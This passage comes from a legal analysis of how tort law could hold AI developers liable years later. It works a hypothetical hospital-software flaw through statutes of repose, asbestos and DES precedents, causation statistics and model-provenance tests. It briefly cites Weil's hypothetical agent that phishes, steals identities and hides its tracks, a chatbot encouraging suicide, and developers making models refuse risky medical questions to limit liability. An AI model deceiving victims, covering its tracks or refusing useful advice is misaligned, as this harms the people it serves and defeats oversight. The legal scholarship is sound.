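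Counting from each download would be closest to the rule for aircraft, since each copy would have its own time limit. But the developer of an open-weight model would rarely know when the period for a particular copy had started. GARA's House sponsor explained that a used propeller with three years left would still have three years if someone moved it to another aircraft, but the distinction between new and used parts has little meaning for weights, because a copy from a stranger is as good as one from the developer. New periods might also keep starting indefinitely for a popular model. People were still downloading all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in huge numbers in 2026, five years after its release.

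The developer of a hosted model runs it anew for each request. A claimant could argue that each harmful answer is a new act, so a repose period would seldom matter unless the harm came long after the answer. If the weights stay on a download site, the claimant might argue that the developer acted culpably by leaving them there after learning of a danger. That argument could extend the time allowed under a statute like North Carolina's, which counts from the last culpable act. The developer would reply that it had merely failed to correct an old mistake, as in the Cessna case.

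For open weights, the most workable starting date for the time limit is probably the date the developer published the version that caused the harm. Both sides can prove that date, and it is the last point at which the developer had full control of that version. But under a ten-year limit, if a firm built a product on the model nine years after publication, its customers would have only one year to sue the developer.

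### The test case under each rule

The table returns to the original dates: publication in January 2027, injury in March 2033 and discovery of the cause in June 2036. It assumes the patients could not reasonably have found the cause earlier.

| Rule | Last date to sue the developer | Time left after the cause is known |
|---|---|---|
| Three years from the injury | March 2036 | None: three months too late |
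| Three years from discovery of the injury | March 2036 | None: three months too late |
| Three years from discovery of the cause | June 2039 | Three years |
| Three years from discovery of the cause, but no suit more than ten years after publication | January 2037 | Seven months |
| Three years from discovery of the cause, if the injury occurred within ten years of publication | June 2039 | Three years |

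A discovery rule helps these patients only if the time limit starts when they discover the cause of their injury, since they knew at once that they were hurt. Even then, the developer would dispute the date. It could argue that the flawed code was in the hospital's software all along and that a competent investigator would have found it in 2033. The patients would answer that they reasonably relied on the investigators who blamed a stolen password.

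New York's extension would give the claimants until June 2037 to sue, if a court accepted that it applied. They learned the cause three years and three months after the injury, within the five-year limit. But they would also have to prove that the technical knowledge needed to identify the cause did not exist by March 2036. The developer would argue that it did, because programmers have long understood missing permission checks, and that nobody had looked.

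North Carolina's statute of repose in the CTS case required claimants to sue within ten years, whereas GARA requires only that the accident happen within its period. The patients were injured about six years after publication, so a ten-year rule that worked like GARA's would not bar their claims. Under a rule like North Carolina's, they would have seven months to find lawyers, hire experts and sue the developer. If the researcher had published her findings in February 2037, they would have had no time. Their claim against the firm that sold the software would last longer, because the ten years would run from the sale in 2029.

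Time limits could leave children better or worse off than adults. A patient who turned ten in March 2033 would turn 18 in March 2041. If the state suspended a three-year limitation period until then, she could sue until March 2044, even under the rule that the period runs from the injury. But a repose period that required her to sue by January 2037 would end her claim when she was 13, unless the statute made an exception for minors.

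## Liability for dangers unknown at release

Even if the patients in the test case sue in time, the developer can argue that nobody could have known about the flaw when it published the weights in January 2027. Whether this defense defeats the claim depends on what the developer could have discovered and whether its ignorance matters under the rule the patients rely on.

Negligence law requires a company to guard only against foreseeable harm, meaning the kind of harm a reasonable company in its position would have anticipated. Harm can be foreseeable even if its details are not. The developer of a model that writes software can foresee that some of the code will have security holes and that criminals will exploit them, even if it cannot predict which hospital they will attack. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes it. Insecure code was plainly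 foreseeable in 2027, but it is more debatable whether this particular omission was.

Courts judge whether a harm was foreseeable only after it has happened, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was. By 2036 the jurors would know which check was missing and which request to the model would have revealed the flaw, whereas the developer's testers in 2026 had to choose among an enormous number of possible requests. A long delay makes the bias worse, because testing for the flaw may have become routine by then and the old test plan will look careless.

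The state-of-the-art defence is that the danger could not have been discovered with the knowledge available at the time. It fits easily into negligence, since even a careful company cannot act on knowledge that nobody has. Whether it belongs in strict product liability is harder to settle, because claimants there are not supposed to have to prove carelessness. American courts argued about this most fiercely in asbestos cases.

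### What the asbestos makers knew

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation for more than thirty years, developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, and died before his case came to trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict against makers of the insulation. The court held each manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert and expected it to test its products and keep up with research. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for a danger it had never noticed, but only if an expert could have discovered that danger.

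The date the danger became discoverable was therefore crucial, and the two sides put it about thirty years apart. A federal trial judge in Texas concluded in 1981 that the industry could be taken to have known of the danger by the mid-1930s. The makers replied that American doctors did not recognise a hazard from insulation products until the 1960s. Before then, they said, people believed that asbestos endangered only textile mill workers, who breathed far more dust than workers in places such as shipyards.

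An AI developer could similarly argue that researchers had shown a weakness only in small experimental models, as Clarke and colleagues did with poisoned data, and that nobody knew it affected commercial models.

The makers gave this account in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), a New Jersey Supreme Court case that combined six suits by workers and their families over exposure dating back to the 1930s. The workers claimed that the products had carried no warning before the 1960s, and they asked the court to strike out the state-of-the-art defence. In deciding that request, the court assumed that the makers' account was true but still rejected the defence, by six votes to none.

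### Why New Jersey refused the defence

Under New Jersey law, a product was reasonably safe only if its usefulness outweighed its risk and the maker had reduced the risk as far as it could without making the product less useful. A car without seat belts does more good than harm but fails the second requirement. The court thought a warning was like a seat belt because both make a product safer at almost no cost.

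At the time, New Jersey courts asked whether a seller who knew of the danger would have been careless to sell the product as it was. They assumed, as a legal fiction, that the seller did know, so a company could already be liable for a danger it had no way of finding. The New Jersey Supreme Court saw no reason to make an exception for dangers that nobody else knew about either. It borrowed an argument from the legal scholar Page Keeton that if a company must pay for a danger only a genius could have discovered, it should also pay for an equal danger that nobody could have discovered.

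This argument will not persuade someone who thinks companies should be liable only for dangers a competent expert would find, since that person would excuse the company in both cases. The case for liability therefore depends more on the court's policy reasons.

One argument for holding manufacturers liable was that they can insure against injuries and add the cost to their prices, so that the people who profit from a product or use it pay for the harm. The manufacturers objected that nobody can price an unknown hazard, and that the public would bear the cost through generally higher premiums. The court conceded some truth in this but still thought spreading the cost was better than leaving sick workers to bear it.

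In a 2012 case that Ramakrishnan cites, California's highest court doubted that the maker of a non-defective component could insure against unknowable risks in every product that others might combine with it. The developer of an open-weight model is in a similar position, because it does not know what other companies will build with the model.

The makers also argued that liability cannot prevent accidents that nobody can foresee. The court replied that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research. The court's argument applies well to AI because the leading developers employ so many of the specialists. If they neglect a line of research, they are partly responsible for what the field doesn't know. But the argument justifies liability only for dangers that more research would have revealed, and liability can also discourage a company from doing that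 research.

Finally, the court expected trials about knowability to be slow and confusing. A danger counts as knowable if a scientist could have found it with the tests of the time, even if none did. Each side would need experts in the history of science. If the industry had spent too little on research, those experts would also have to estimate what it would have learned by spending more.

An AI case might be easier in one respect, because anyone who still has the 2027 weights can run a test available in 2027 on them in 2036, whereas nobody can now examine the shipyard workers of 1935. The result would show whether the test could have revealed the flaw, but not whether a careful developer would have thought to run it.

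All this rested on the view that it is fairer for companies and their customers to bear an unforeseen cost than for an innocent victim to bear it. Abbas defends a similar view in *Corporations Choose Differently*. Critics of strict liability say that responsibility requires choice, and that a company that takes precautions has chosen not to harm anyone. Abbas answers that businesses often choose risky or innovative activities for profit, even though precautions cannot make those activities safe enough. This argument is more convincing for a developer that knows it does not fully understand its model than for the maker of a product that everyone believed was harmless.

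### The retreat in *Feldman*

In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court reconsidered its position from two years earlier. Carol Ann Feldman had grey teeth because she had taken a tetracycline, a type of antibiotic, as a small child. Her father, a doctor, said he had given her one called Declomycin seven or more times between 1960 and 1963. Its maker, Lederle Laboratories, disputed that the drug was Declomycin and said that even if it was, the side effect was unknown at the time. The court's opinion sets out how the evidence accumulated.

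| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1956 | An article reports that tetracycline builds up in the growing bones and teeth of mice |
| 1959 | Lederle starts selling Declomycin; an article reports dark stains in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses of tetracycline |
| November 1962 | Lederle proposes a warning for all its tetracyclines to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
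| Early 1963 | The FDA approves the warning for other tetracyclines but finds practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin |
| 1963 | Eight doctors complain to Lederle that Declomycin is staining teeth |
| December 1963 | Lederle adds the warning to Declomycin |

Feldman's expert thought Lederle should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert pointed out that the early patient reports concerned only children on massive doses, and that permanent teeth developing in 1959 would not come through for two and a half years. One reading of his testimony is that the link could be recognized only in hindsight.

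The court held that a drug company must warn of dangers it knows about or should know about from reasonably obtainable information. The company must meet the standard of an expert and keep up with research. If a substantial number of doctors or consumers complain, it must warn without waiting for a definitive study. The court also made the company prove that the information was not available, which matters a great deal when a case comes to trial decades later and the records are gone. The court reversed the earlier decision, which had favoured Lederle, and sent the case back.

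But the court would not hold companies liable for failing to warn of unknowable dangers. It said it would disagree with *Beshada* if that decision meant that it never mattered whether a danger could have been known, and it observed that "a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing." A notice that an AI model may behave unexpectedly is no more useful, because a firm that writes hospital software, for example, could not use it to decide which lines of code to check.

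The *Beshada* rule remained in force for asbestos. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that asbestos manufacturers still could not use the defence under New Jersey law, and that singling them out did not violate their right to equal protection. A New Jersey court opinion restated the rule in 2020. Treating asbestos differently is hard to reconcile with the original reasoning, since the arguments about insurance, research and innocent victims apply to other products too.

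The choice between the two rules does not always decide a case. *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a commentary critical of *Beshada*, describes an asbestos claimant who gave up the benefit of that decision to seek punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The commentary reports that the jury heard the case as a negligence claim and found for the manufacturer. This was a single trial, but hindsight evidently does not always defeat a defendant.

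### Duties that continue after release

A danger that nobody could have found at release may be well known three years later. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan quotes, Pennsylvania's highest court described a drug maker's duty as a continuum, from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to withdrawing the drug once the maker knows or should know that nobody should use it.

In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) writes that the FDA recognizes it must revise its approach to medical devices that change as they learn from use. She expects a shift from approval before sale towards monitoring afterwards, and thinks product liability should help bring out information in the meantime.

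A developer that hosts its model can do everything these duties might require. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall or correct the copies people already have, but it can still read security research, invite reports of faults and keep testing its own copy. *Feldman* suggests that such a developer could not ignore a large number of complaints. The developer can also post a notice where people download the model and contact the companies it knows are using it.

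The difficulty of finding users also affects whether a developer has a duty to warn them. Under the Restatement (Third), that duty depends on whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning, whether it can reach them effectively, and whether the risk justifies the burden. A developer with no list of users could argue that it cannot identify them, but that would be a poor excuse if it could easily have let downloaders leave an address for safety notices. The Restatement generally requires a recall only if the government orders it or the seller has undertaken it voluntarily.

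A claimant would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. New Jersey courts presume that a worker who receives an adequate warning will follow it, unless the defendant proves otherwise. It is unclear whether they would presume the same of a software firm that may never have seen the notice.

In the test case, the developer's liability for failing to warn depends on when the first reports arrived. If programmers had told the developer in 2030 that its model kept leaving out permission checks, it should have warned users, and the firm would have had up to three years to search its hospital software before the attack. If nobody noticed the pattern until June 2036, a duty to warn could protect only future patients. Withdrawing the weights would not have helped in either case, because the faulty code was already in the hospital. The warning would have had to tell users to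 check programs the model had written years before, and no court has yet decided whether the duty goes that far.

### Whether negligence can reach unpredictable behaviour

Some AI systems may cause harm that no known precaution would have prevented. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) says he thinks negligence is badly suited to such cases because courts ask narrow questions about care. In his example, an SUV hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

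Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and there might not be one. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer liable in such a case if neither the user nor any company that modified the model was at fault.

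In passages of *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026) that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that negligence "has no purchase" on harm from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent." He would therefore impose strict liability on the development of the most advanced models. A developer would then have to count the full cost of possible harm when deciding whether to release a model, as well as how carefully to test it.

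Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Besides *Lance*, he cites an English case about a passer-by hit by a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. In his view, society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, so courts do not ask whether a driver should have made a trip. He thinks society has not accepted the release of dangerous AI systems in the same way.

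He also found no AI developer that had defended a suit over a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that admitted releasing a model whose dangers it could not control would invite punitive damages.

The last point is weaker than the others. Few such suits exist, and a defendant that can list its precautions doesn't need a riskier argument. Ramakrishnan is right that a decision to release can be negligent. But *Lance* concerned a company that knew, or should have known, that its drug was too harmful for anyone to use. The ruling helps victims when the developer had good reason to expect serious harm, even if it couldn't tell what kind. It does little for someone injured by a useful model that seemed safe enough to release, and Weil's objection still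 holds for those cases.

Ramakrishnan accepts that result because much of the benefit of a general-purpose model goes to people other than its developer. If the developer had to pay whenever a medical chatbot suggested a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong, it might make the chatbot refuse to answer, and patients would lose good advice along with the bad. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposed subsidies for AI work with wide benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that these would solve the problem, because even a heavily subsidised developer would gain by making its model refuse risky questions unless the subsidy depended on answering them.

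The two therefore disagree more about who should bear the losses that remain after reasonable care than about what negligence can cover. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, suggests assigning those losses separately for each kind of risk, based on who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not make AI financial advisers pay for market losses, for example, because they cannot control the market and the losses are uninsurable.

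In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) likewise reject a single rule for all AI. They would use negligence for some applications and harms, and product liability, strict liability or special legislation for others. This approach creates uncertainty about which rule applies, especially for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot know at release whether people will use it for diagnosis, finance or hospital software.

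### Inferring fault from a malfunction

A victim with a good negligence claim may still struggle to prove it, because nobody can tell from a model's weights why it gave a particular answer. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many scholars favour strict liability for this reason, although he thinks the standard theory is biased towards it. Abraham and Sharkey consider the problem exaggerated, since a court can judge whether the company behaved reasonably, or whether the design was defective, without knowing how the model produced the answer.

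Ramakrishnan proposes a more direct remedy, which he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If a claimant shows that a model behaved in a plainly flawed way, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts already allow a similar inference in negligence cases when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from carelessness, and many states allow one for products that clearly malfunction.

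His clearest example is a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. For harder cases, he suggests that a court could ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, whether it violated clear expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions for the model.

The missing permission check meets some of these tests better than others. A programmer who forgets one commits no crime, so the comparison with a human wrongdoer fails. Users expect code that handles drug doses to check who is sending a request, but they also know that models make mistakes and that a firm should review the code they write. The patients' best argument would be that the developer had trained the model to write secure code and the model repeatedly failed to.

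The inference would also be weaker because the firm had fine-tuned the model. Ramakrishnan himself thinks a developer should not normally be liable when a university carelessly fine-tunes the developer's weights and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. But in the test case, the same check is missing from unrelated programs by other companies, which suggests the flaw was in the original model.

The doctrine would be especially useful after nine years, when the patients may be unable to find out how the developer tested its model. The stronger version could be unfair to a careful developer that had since lost its records. A court could reduce the unfairness by applying that version only to companies that should have kept their records.

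### The test case with and without a discoverable flaw

On these facts, the developer has a weak state-of-the-art defence. Programmers understood missing permission checks long before 2027, and a tester could have found this flaw by asking the model for enough programs that handle network requests. The patients would still have to persuade a jury that a careful developer would have run that test.

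Now suppose that the flaw appeared only after fine-tuning, and that no test available in 2026 could have revealed it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that nobody can rule out such a weakness by questioning a model. The assumption is still demanding, because a developer also has the weights and can try some further training itself. But it cannot try every kind that a customer might use, so some of these flaws could be undiscoverable.

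| Rule | A test could have found the flaw | No test could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Patients win if a careful developer would have run the test | Patients win only if releasing the model was itself careless |
| Product liability under *Feldman* | Patients win if an expert could reasonably have found the flaw | Developer has a defence |
| Product liability under *Beshada* | The developer's ignorance is no defence | The developer's ignorance is no defence |
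| Negligence with a malfunction inference | Jury may infer carelessness if the missing check counts as a malfunction | Developer can rebut the inference |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |

The product liability rules help these patients only if a court treats the weights as a product, and New Jersey now confines *Beshada* largely to asbestos. An ordinary negligence claim would probably fail too if the flaw was undiscoverable. The model was useful and the apparent risk was an occasional programming mistake, so releasing it was probably reasonable. Weil's preferred rule would not help them either, because a model that sometimes writes faulty code is hard to describe as abnormally dangerous. A legislature that wanted the patients to recover from the developer would have to adopt something close to *Beshada* for AI, and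 the patients would still have to prove that the missing check came from the developer's model.

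## Proving what caused a harm years later

Whichever liability rule applies, the patients in the test case must prove that the developer's model caused their injuries. Lawyers divide this into general causation (something can cause a certain kind of harm) and specific causation (it caused this claimant's harm). For example, cigarettes can cause lung cancer, but a particular smoker may have developed it from asbestos at work.

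General causation may be fairly easy to prove for an AI model, even after many years. Anyone who has the 2027 weights in 2036 can ask the model for thousands of programs and count how often the permission check is missing. Specific causation gets harder to prove with time, because it depends on which model the firm used, who wrote the faulty lines and what happened to the code afterwards.

### From group statistics to a single claimant

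Doctors can rarely tell from a tumour what caused it, so courts often rely on epidemiology. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that epidemiologists study whether exposure to a substance is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs in a population. They express the result as a relative risk (RR), the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people.

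Suppose 100 in 100,000 unexposed people get a disease, compared with 150 in 100,000 exposed people. The relative risk (RR) is 1.5. Of the 150 exposed patients, 50 are extra cases, so the chance that the exposure caused any one patient's disease is 50/150, or one in three. In general, this chance is (RR − 1)/RR.

| Relative risk | Cases per 100,000 exposed people | Extra cases | Chance that the exposure caused a given case |
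|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

A civil claimant normally has to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm, so courts often look for a relative risk above 2. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists decisions on this threshold, including a 2001 federal ruling in New York that required it and a 2005 appeal that discussed it without adopting it.

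The threshold is crude. At a relative risk of 1.5, all 150 patients could lose their cases, including the 50 whom the exposure injured. All 300 could win at a relative risk of 3, even though 100 of them would have fallen ill anyway.

The formula also depends on several assumptions. One is that the exposure caused the extra cases. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, imagine a study in which heavy drinkers develop emphysema at twice the usual rate. If drinkers are also more likely to smoke, smoking may explain some or all of the difference. Another assumption is that the claimant resembles the average exposed person, since someone with a much heavier exposure may be more likely to have been harmed by it.

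Finally, the formula assumes that the exposure adds cases rather than just bringing them forward. If a drug caused heart attacks five years early in people who would have had them anyway, a study that counted attacks over a lifetime would find a relative risk of 1. The formula would then put the chance of causation at zero, although the drug had harmed each of those patients. The official guide for judges treats such diseases as an exception. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) objects that researchers can calculate the relative risk within specific periods after the first exposure. That could reveal the drug's effect, but the result might depend on which period the experts chose.

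The same arithmetic works for code. Suppose programmers leave out the permission check in 2% of programs of a certain kind, and the 2027 model leaves it out in 6%. The relative risk is 3, so there is a 67% chance that a programmer would have included the missing check.

That may still not be enough for a negligence claim, because the patients have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that its model did. Ramakrishnan notes that scholars call this requirement "tortious-aspect causation". If careful testing would have lowered the model's error rate only from 6% to 4%, the relevant relative risk is 6/4, or 1.5. The probability that carelessness caused a given patient's injury then falls to 33%, which is too low to prove negligence caused it, even though the model probably did.

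Weil sees this requirement as a reason for strict liability, since a model's opacity makes it hard to show what more testing would have achieved. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax proof of causation when a whole category of deserving claimants would otherwise lose. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In an older case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crew member who had gone overboard and had not been seen for more than five hours. The court awarded full damages although nobody could show that a rescue attempt would have succeeded.

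Judges are more willing to let a jury decide what caused a harm when the evidence of fault is strong, and AI companies may leave plenty of it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that no other industry has documented its own foreseeable risks so loudly. A developer's public warnings do not show that its model wrote a particular line of code, but they could make a judge more willing to send that question to a jury. The developer would cite the same warnings as evidence that it took the dangers seriously.

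### A drug with hundreds of makers

Even a claimant who knows what kind of product injured her may not know who made it. This happened to the daughters of women who took DES, a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. Doctors prescribed it from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, its use declined after studies in the 1950s showed that it did not work, but an estimated 5 to 10 million American mothers and children were exposed to it.

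The drug DES caused harm that appeared a generation later. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* recounts how doctors at a Boston hospital in the 1960s diagnosed vaginal cancer in seven women aged 15 to 22 within three years. Such a cluster was unheard of at that age, so researchers looked into the patients' family histories and found that their mothers had taken DES while pregnant. In 1971 the FDA told doctors to stop prescribing it to pregnant women.

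DES daughters have about 40 times the usual risk of this cancer, clear cell adenocarcinoma, although only about one in 1,000 develops it. The formula gives a 97.5% chance that DES caused a given case. Breast cancer would be much harder to attribute to the drug. The National Cancer Institute cites a 2006 American study that found about twice the usual risk after age 40, which is at the legal threshold, and a 2010 European study that found no difference.

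The main problem for a daughter with clear cell cancer was identifying the manufacturer. Nobody had patented DES, and all of it was chemically identical. Pharmacists usually filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had. By the time the daughters fell ill, records had disappeared and witnesses had died. Most of the early suits that reached a decision failed because the claimant could not name the company that had made her mother's pills.

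### *Sindell* and market shares

Judith Sindell sued eleven drug companies after having a malignant tumour removed. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California first considered whether existing law could help her. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court had made each hunter prove that he was not responsible, and held both liable for the whole loss when neither could.

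The judges would not apply that rule directly to DES. Both hunters had been in court, whereas about 200 companies had made DES and the appeal involved only five of them, so the culprit might well have been absent. The judges also found that the companies had not agreed to act carelessly just by copying one another's testing and marketing. They declined to hold the whole industry responsible for its common safety standards, partly because there were so many companies and partly because the FDA had shaped those standards.

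The court instead created market-share liability, by four votes to three. If a claimant sues the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each company must pay a share of the loss equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

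The majority's main argument was that each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. Suppose 100 daughters each lose $10 million, and one company made 40% of the pills. Its pills probably injured about 40 of them, for a total loss of $400 million. Under the new rule, it pays $4 million to each of the 100 women, which also comes to $400 million.

Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay a claimant whom it had very probably never harmed, and that the majority had not said how large a "substantial" share must be. His first objection holds in any single case, and the majority's answer to it works only over many cases. That answer also requires that one company's pills be about as dangerous as another's and that someone can work out the market shares.

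### *Hymowitz* and the missing company

The New York Court of Appeals adopted a different version of market-share liability in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989). The claimants, whose expired claims the legislature had revived, faced about 300 possible manufacturers. California's courts had spent years trying to establish local market shares before settling on national ones, so New York used national shares from the start.

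A company's share of the national market might not match the harm it had caused in New York, so the court based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy therefore had to pay even if it could prove that it had not made the mother's pills. The court thought it would be a windfall for a company to escape liability because its pills happened to have a memorable shape. Judge Mollen disagreed and would have released any company that could prove it had not made the mother's pills.

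Both states also had to decide who bears the share of a company that has closed. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that each company owes only its own share, so the claimant bears the closed company's share. New York took the same approach. The table applies these rules to a $10 million loss and four companies.

| Company's market share | All four can pay | The 30% company is gone | The 30% company is gone, with enlarged shares (rejected in *Brown*) |
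|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $4 million | $4 million | $5.71 million |
| 30% | $3 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20% | $2 million | $2 million | $2.86 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $1 million | $1.43 million |
| Claimant receives | $10 million | $7 million | $10 million |

Mollen favoured joint and several liability for companies that could not clear themselves. The claimant could then collect the full $10 million from any remaining company, even the one with 10% of the market.

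Washington State's courts presume that all the companies have equal shares until a company proves its own, a rule that rewards good records. Suppose the 40% and 20% companies prove their shares, but the 10% company has lost its sales records and nobody can establish the missing company's share. The 10% company then pays the remaining $4 million.

Missouri and Iowa rejected market-share claims over DES altogether. The New York Court of Appeals, which allowed them, called DES "a singular case", citing the identical product, the long delay and the legislature's decision to revive old claims. An AI claimant would have to persuade a court to extend a doctrine that the courts that created it had tried to limit.

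### Several causes at once

Asbestos workers had often handled several companies' products over decades, and no doctor could tell which company's fibres had made them ill. The ordinary test required a worker to show that he would have stayed healthy without one particular company's asbestos. Courts relaxed this requirement, and Ramakrishnan considers their response the most important practical example of relaxed proof, ahead of the better-known DES cases.

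Green and colleagues describe a test that a number of courts adopted in asbestos cases. The worker must show that his employer regularly used the defendant's product, that he worked near it, and that he was exposed to it for an extended period. He does not have to trace the harmful fibres to a single company, but he cannot sue every asbestos manufacturer in the country.

This approach would suit gradual harm from AI. Suppose a hospital used three companies' models over ten years to set drug doses, and each model set them slightly too high. If a patient whose kidneys failed showed that the hospital had regularly used each model for her prescriptions, a court could treat all three as causes.

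It fits the test case badly, because the injuries came from one missing check rather than an accumulation of small errors. If the firm's records showed it had used only two companies' models to write the software, the patients would do better to rely on *Summers v. Tice*. They would then have to prove that both developers had been careless, as both hunters were in that case.

### Whether AI models are interchangeable

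Market-share liability was defensible for DES because every company sold the same chemical. Copies of one AI model are also identical, but they all come from the same developer, so dividing the loss by market share would serve no purpose. The method is useful only when several developers' models might have caused the harm, but those models, unlike the DES sold by different companies, differ from one another.

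Suppose two developers' models each wrote half of the hospital software on the market, but one leaves out permission checks five times as often as the other. If nobody knows which model wrote a faulty program, dividing a $12 million loss according to market share would make each developer pay $6 million. But the worse model probably wrote five out of every six faulty programs. If each developer paid in proportion to the risk it had created, the developer of the worse model would pay $10 million and the other would pay $2 million.

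Wisconsin's courts used a version of this second method for DES, treating market share as only one piece of evidence about risk. New York rejected it because juries would have had to assess scores of companies in each of hundreds of cases. The method might be more practical for AI, since experts could give all the candidate models the same requests and count the errors. But different requests could produce different rankings, so the parties would argue about which ones resembled the firm's real work.

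Market shares would also be hard to measure. A drug company's sales give some indication of how many pills people took, but downloads of a free model are a poor measure of how much code it wrote. Market-share liability would be most reasonable for models that share an origin and a flaw, such as several companies' lightly modified versions of one open model. Even then, someone would have to estimate how much each version was used.

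### Missing logs

With a hosted model, the developer's logs may settle the matter, because they can show that the firm's account requested a particular function on a particular day and that the model's answer lacked the check. The patients could ask a court to order the developer to hand over the logs, if it still has them.

An open-weight developer has no such logs, and Ramakrishnan thinks this could make open release more attractive to a developer worried about lawsuits. In the test case, the firm that built the hospital software would be the best source. Programmers usually keep a version history of each change to a program, but it might name only the employee who saved the file unless the firm also recorded which model produced the change.

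The faulty lines may also have more than one author. One model could draft a function, another could revise it, and an employee could delete the check while fixing something else. A version history can help distinguish these changes, but only if the firm saved the code at each stage.

### Tracing a model's descent

Suppose the firm's records show that its own fine-tuned model wrote the code, but the developer denies that this model came from its weights. Researchers have developed tests for such disputes, many of them black-box tests that compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of the developer's model.

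*Witness Overlap* (2026) reports error rates for one such test, by Nikolic and colleagues, on 176 language models. The test identified 146 of 160 pairs in which one model descended from the other, and it falsely matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Because it missed about 9% of true descendants, a negative result does not clear a developer.

The strength of a positive result depends on how the claimant found the model. At a rate of one false match in 2,400, a search through 100,000 unrelated models would produce about 42 false matches. A match is strong evidence if the firm's emails already mention the developer's model, and much weaker if it comes from a search of everything on a download site. The error rate is also imprecise because it is based on a single false match.

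Developers of these tests have started to consider their legal use. *Stemma* (2026) notes that a false claim about a model's origin can have substantial legal and reputational consequences, so it measures how many true descendants a test finds when it may wrongly match at most 1% of unrelated pairs. That limit is about 24 times the false-match rate in *Witness Overlap*. The *Stemma* benchmark has 770 pairs of models, including merged models and models trained on another model's answers, which are harder to recognise than simple fine-tuned copies.

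A merged model has more than one ancestor, so a test that returns only the closest match could let another developer escape liability. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely relatives. In a trial with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the method achieved 96% coverage of the true relatives, and its sets averaged 2.1 models, so they seldom included an unrelated one.

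These methods need access to the suspect model, which the firm may have deleted long before 2036. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that can also work on text alone. Developers shuffle their training examples, and a model tends to remember the later ones better. If a text fits the later examples better than the earlier ones, it probably came from that model or a descendant. An unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, so the researchers can set a limit on false matches.

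This test requires a record of the order in which the developer used its training data. A developer accused of causing harm would have little reason to volunteer that record, and might no longer have it after nine years. Statistical tests also need enough text to distinguish a pattern from chance, and the faulty function in the hospital software may be only a few dozen lines long.

To show that the firm's model inherited the flaw, experts would have to give the original and the fine-tuned model the same requests, because even a perfect test of descent would show only that one model came from the other. If both left out the check 6% of the time, the flaw probably came from the original. If the original left it out 6% of the time and the fine-tuned model 12%, fine-tuning would account for about half of the fine-tuned model's errors.

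### Record-keeping and the burden of proof

Requiring companies to keep the right records would reduce most of these difficulties. The table lists what the patients must prove in 2036 and who could have the evidence.

| What the patients must prove | Best evidence | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can leave out the check | Repeated tests of the weights | Anyone with a copy |
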